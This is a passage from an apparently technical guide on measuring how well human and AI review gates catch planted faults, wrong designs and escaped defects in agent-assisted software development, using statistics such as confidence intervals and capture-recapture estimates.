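where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of planted faults and *z* is 1.96. Here the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the team planted 80 faults and the reviewers caught 48, it would run from 49% to 70%. A rise from 12 catches to 15 in the next quarter would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. The numbers are even less useful for judging individuals, because an engineer who catches 60% of faults in the long run will catch two or fewer out of five about a third of the time.

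The team must also count how many sound changes the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 faults.

To plant a code bug, someone who won't review the PR can remove one necessary line from a sound change, such as the check for an earlier refund. Planting a wrong design takes more work because the plan, code and tests must all agree with it. The person planting it can change one decision in the plan for a real request, then let the agents build the result as usual. For example, the plan might count the 30-day refund period from purchase when the owner asked for it to start at delivery. The team can use the altered plan to test the plan review, or the finished PR to test the code review.

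A test of a review gate should report code bugs and wrong designs separately. A gate that catches 12 of 20 problems might catch nine of the ten code bugs but only three of the ten wrong designs, which would mean it works well for bugs but badly for bad decisions.

Planted faults also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 test images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% contained a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. An officer who learns to spot the artifacts can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

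An unusual author name or a missing discussion could reveal that a PR contains a planted fault. Before a test round starts, the team can show ten PR pages, with the code hidden, to an engineer who is not taking part. If the engineer can identify the PRs with planted faults, the reviewers probably can too.

### Whether planting changes what reviewers notice

Planted faults may also reduce people's tendency to miss things that rarely occur. Breast cancer screening in North America has this problem because only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also decide faster that nothing is there when targets are rare.

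Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a remedy for people's tendency to miss rare targets. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, and one in ten of the ordinary images contained a T. Adding 50 extra trials to a set of 250, with feedback after each extra trial, raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary images. The extra trials worked about equally well grouped together or scattered through the set.

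When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets must closely resemble the real ones. If the refund team plants only rounding errors, its reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at noticing store credit. Searching for letters is far simpler than reading code, and the students met planted targets much more often than an engineer would, so code reviewers might not improve in the same way.

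### Keeping planted faults out of the product

A planted fault must not reach customers, even if every reviewer approves it. Before the PR opens, the harness should add the version containing the fault to a list of versions that the repository blocks from being merged or deployed. The block must also cover any later version built on that one. Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but the review page must not show the list.

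The team should first test the block with a harmless change, such as a misspelled comment, and confirm that approving the change doesn't release it. Other agents must not read the planted plan, or they may start building on it. After the verdict, the harness notifies the reviewer of the fault, closes the PR and deletes the branch.

Teams need a separate copy of the system to test gates on irreversible actions. Jarmak recommends running such tests in a contained environment, because a failed test of a live gate becomes an incident. In the copy, the team can reject a request, let a request expire, switch off the approval service, and try another route to the same action. The action should not run in any of these cases.

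### Reviewing approved work again

A second review of approved changes measures how well the gate handles real work. The harness picks the changes at random, and an engineer who took no part in them reviews the same version with the same evidence, without seeing the original verdict. Adding a few rejected changes to the sample keeps the engineer from assuming that everything passed and reveals changes the gate was wrong to reject.

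Suppose the reviewers approved 300 changes in a quarter and rightly rejected 40. A second engineer reviews 30 of the approved changes and finds serious faults in three. That suggests about 30 of the 300 approved changes have serious faults, so the gate caught roughly 40 of 70 bad changes, or 57%. The 95% interval for the share of approved changes with serious faults is wide, from about 3% to 26%.

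The second engineer also misses faults. If they find only 60%, the best estimate rises to 50 wrong changes and the gate's catch rate falls to 44%. A sample with no faults doesn't prove that the gate is sound. If nearly 10% of approved changes were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of containing none. If faults were as rare as cancers in breast screening, a sample that size would contain none about nine times in ten, so planted faults are a better test for rare mistakes.

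*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) shows why the second reviewer should judge without knowing the first result. Kwon compared two ways of instructing an AI reviewer on five files, and the original runs marked seven different findings as most severe. Graders from three model families then judged the findings without seeing the original grades or the instructions behind them. None gave any finding the top severity grade, and Kwon withdrew the claim that rested on the original grades. The study is small and has a single author, but Kwon had good reason to prefer the original result.

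### Estimating the faults nobody found

Comparing what two reviewers find separately can also provide an estimate of how many problems both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose one engineer finds 12 faults in the refund specification and another finds 10, with 6 in common. (The numbers are illustrative.) The second engineer found 6 of the 12 faults the first had found, which suggests a catch rate of one half. The second engineer's 10 faults are then about half of the total. In general,

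*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number they both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 4 faults in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 30, and with 8 it would be 15. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson therefore prefer an interval to a single number in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (2002).

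The method assumes that both engineers read the same version, work independently and recognise when they have found the same fault. It also assumes that an engineer is as likely to find one fault as any other, which is rarely true of software. Suppose a document has 10 obvious faults, which each engineer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each engineer finds 10 faults, of which 6.6 are found by both. The formula then gives an estimate of about 15 faults in total, when there are 30. Since the engineers have found about 13 different faults between them, the estimate implies that one or two remain, when the actual number is nearly 17.

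Sharing notes also makes the estimate too low, because it increases the overlap. If the engineers divide the document between them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. The estimate leaves out any fault that neither engineer could recognise, such as a conflict with a request they never saw.

The two Claude reviewers whose misses overlapped in Shen and colleagues' test provide a rough check of the formula. They rejected 29 and 27 patches, 22 of them in common, so the formula gives 29 × 27 / 22 ≈ 36 wrong patches, well short of the 55 that the researchers had labelled wrong.

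Capture-recapture estimates also tend to be too low for human inspections. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. It found this bias, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on past experience.

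Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Its simplest form estimates the total number of faults by taking the number of different faults found and adding (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one reviewer found, where *k* is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers find 18 different faults, and 8 of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 18 + ¾ × 8 = 24.

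Four separate reviews make sense for the ledger's design but not for an ordinary PR. With only two reviewers, the team should treat the estimate of unseen faults as a minimum, so it has good reason to read the specification again if the estimate is four, but shouldn't stop just because the estimate is zero. Asking the reviewers how many faults they think they missed takes almost no time. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own estimates showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low.

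### Tracing an escaped defect

When a fault gets past every gate, the team should find the first gate that could have caught it. The refund team's list might look like this (the cases are illustrative):

| Escaped defect | First gate that could have caught it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Customers receive store credit | Plan review, because the plan contradicted the request | Show the request beside the plan |
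| The $9.99 refund | Unit tests before the PR opened | Add the property test |
| Two retries pay a customer twice | Review of the interfaces between agents | Review both retry rules together |
| The provider introduces a lower limit on requests | None before release | Monitor failed payments |

A gate could have caught a defect only if the reviewer had the evidence that reveals it or could easily have obtained it. Hindsight makes this hard to judge, so the team can give the original review page, mixed with pages for several sound changes, to an engineer who doesn't know about the defect. If the engineer finds it, the first reviewer probably missed something visible. If several engineers miss it, the page or the gate needs to change.

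The list shows where to spend effort. If six of nine escaped defects were visible in the plan, improving the plan review will help more than adding another code reviewer.

Tracing a bad decision starts with finding the PR that introduced the fault. Yang and colleagues used a standard method that takes the lines a bug fix changed, finds the commits that last touched them, and identifies the PR behind those commits. The method can identify the wrong PR, such as one that only reformatted the line. A quality check by an AI model reduced their 1,168 matches to 736, so a team should confirm each match by hand. The method also can't directly trace a missing line, because no commit ever touched it. Once the team has found the PR, it has to trace the decision back to the plan.

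*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used this kind of tracing to compare agent-written and human-written PRs. The agent-written PRs were slightly less likely to contain a change that introduced a bug. However, tracing starts from bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, so a low count can mean either that the code is good or that few people have looked for faults in it.

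### A test set from the team's own bugs

Each traced defect can become a permanent test case. Yang and colleagues advise teams to build their own version of CRBugBench, which is particularly useful for private code, where AI reviewers did worse.

For each case, the team restores the repository to its state before the faulty PR and adds the PR as the reviewer would have seen it. The team must delete all later history, because the fix would reveal the fault. It should not tell the reviewer that the PR is faulty. The test set should include faults that people caught before the merge as well as those they missed.

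The refund team should add sound PRs to its test set to reveal false alarms, and old plans paired with the owner's request to test whether the gate catches bad decisions. It should keep the whole set where coding agents can't read it, and use only half of it when adjusting the AI reviewer's instructions. The team can then use the other half to check whether the reviewer has improved generally or only on the cases used to adjust it.

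Some cases will be faulty, as a few in CRBugBench still were after weeks of refining the selection. A team with 50 cases can check every one.

### Measures that improve while more faults escape

Teams often judge review by figures that are easy to collect. In this illustration, a team receives 1,000 PRs each quarter, 50 of them wrong:

| | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of PRs reviewed | 70% | 95% |
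| Median time to a verdict | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Comments per review | 2 | 5 |
| Share of faults caught in reviewed PRs | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong PRs that escape | 29 | 36 |

Engineers caught half as many of the faults in the PRs they reviewed, although the first three rows look like progress. The share reviewed rose because they opened nearly every PR, which left less time for each one. Verdicts came faster because they skimmed. Comments increased because they wrote more about names and formatting, which they could judge without understanding the change.

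Briand and colleagues describe another problem with counting inspection findings, which is that a low count can mean a good document or a poor inspection. If managers set a minimum, inspectors may stop once they reach it. Kwon found that the counts also vary between runs. The two sets of instructions produced 49 and 47 findings in the original runs, but 45 and 64 when repeated in separate sessions. In a later test against 24 known issues, runs with each set found almost the same number, 6 and 5.

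These figures can still help a team plan reviewers' time, but they are misleading as evidence that the gate catches faults.

### When to tighten, loosen or remove a gate

A quarterly check for the refund team could include the following (the amounts are illustrative):

1. In a copy of the system, confirm that a rejection, a missed deadline and a broken approval service all stop the action.
2. Plant ten code bugs and ten wrong designs, spread over the quarter.
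3. Review 30 approved and 10 rejected changes again, chosen at random within the tiers that people review.
4. Trace every escaped defect and add it to the test set.
5. Decide what to change, using limits the team set before it saw the results.

If each planted fault takes an hour to prepare and each review takes half an hour, the test requires about 50 hours of work. A small team could start with the plan review and the payment rules.

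The decision depends on how much wrong work reaches the gate and how much of it the gate catches:

| | Much wrong work arrives | Little wrong work arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The gate catches most of it | Keep the gate | Loosen it to a random sample |
| The gate misses most of it | Tighten it | Remove it if mistakes are cheap to reverse, otherwise repair it |

When a team tightens a gate, it should fix the cause it found by tracing the fault. If reviewers lacked the evidence, the team adds it to the page. If they had the evidence and missed the fault, they may need smaller changes, more time or a second reviewer. One serious fault that the gate could have caught is enough reason to tighten it before the quarter ends.

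Loosening needs stronger evidence, so the team should use the pessimistic end of each interval. Suppose a second review of 60 approved changes to the support screen finds no faults. (The numbers are illustrative.) As many as 5% could still be wrong, or 8% if the second reviewer misses four faults in ten. If reviewers catch at most 78% of faults and each escaped fault costs two hours, a review saves no more than

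0.08 × 0.78 × 120 ≈ 7.5 minutes.

Since a review takes ten minutes, the team can switch to a random sample. Ledger deletions still go through a gate, however good the record looks. Jarmak applies the same rule to irreversible actions with a large blast radius.

The team should repair or remove any gate whose rejection doesn't stop the action. Otherwise, people may rely on the gate's approval when nothing is protecting them. If the action is dangerous, the team has to block it until a working gate exists.

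Jarmak also mentions a practitioner's suggestion to give agents more authority once people approve about 95% of their proposals unchanged. No measurement supports that threshold, and the approval rate of the engineer who let 15 faults through would meet it.

A new model or harness can make different mistakes, so old test results are no longer enough to judge whether a gate is adequate. Before switching, the team should run the old and new versions of the AI reviewer on the test set on the same day. If the harness changed, it should also repeat the blocking tests. Gates that the team had loosened return to full review until it completes a new round of planted faults and second reviews. The new faults should imitate mistakes the new model has made.

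A model may change without the team knowing. Kwon's reviewer produced noticeably fewer findings about three months later under the same model name, and Kwon could explain only part of the drop. Running a dozen fixed cases from the test set every month could help the team notice such a shift before the next quarterly check.
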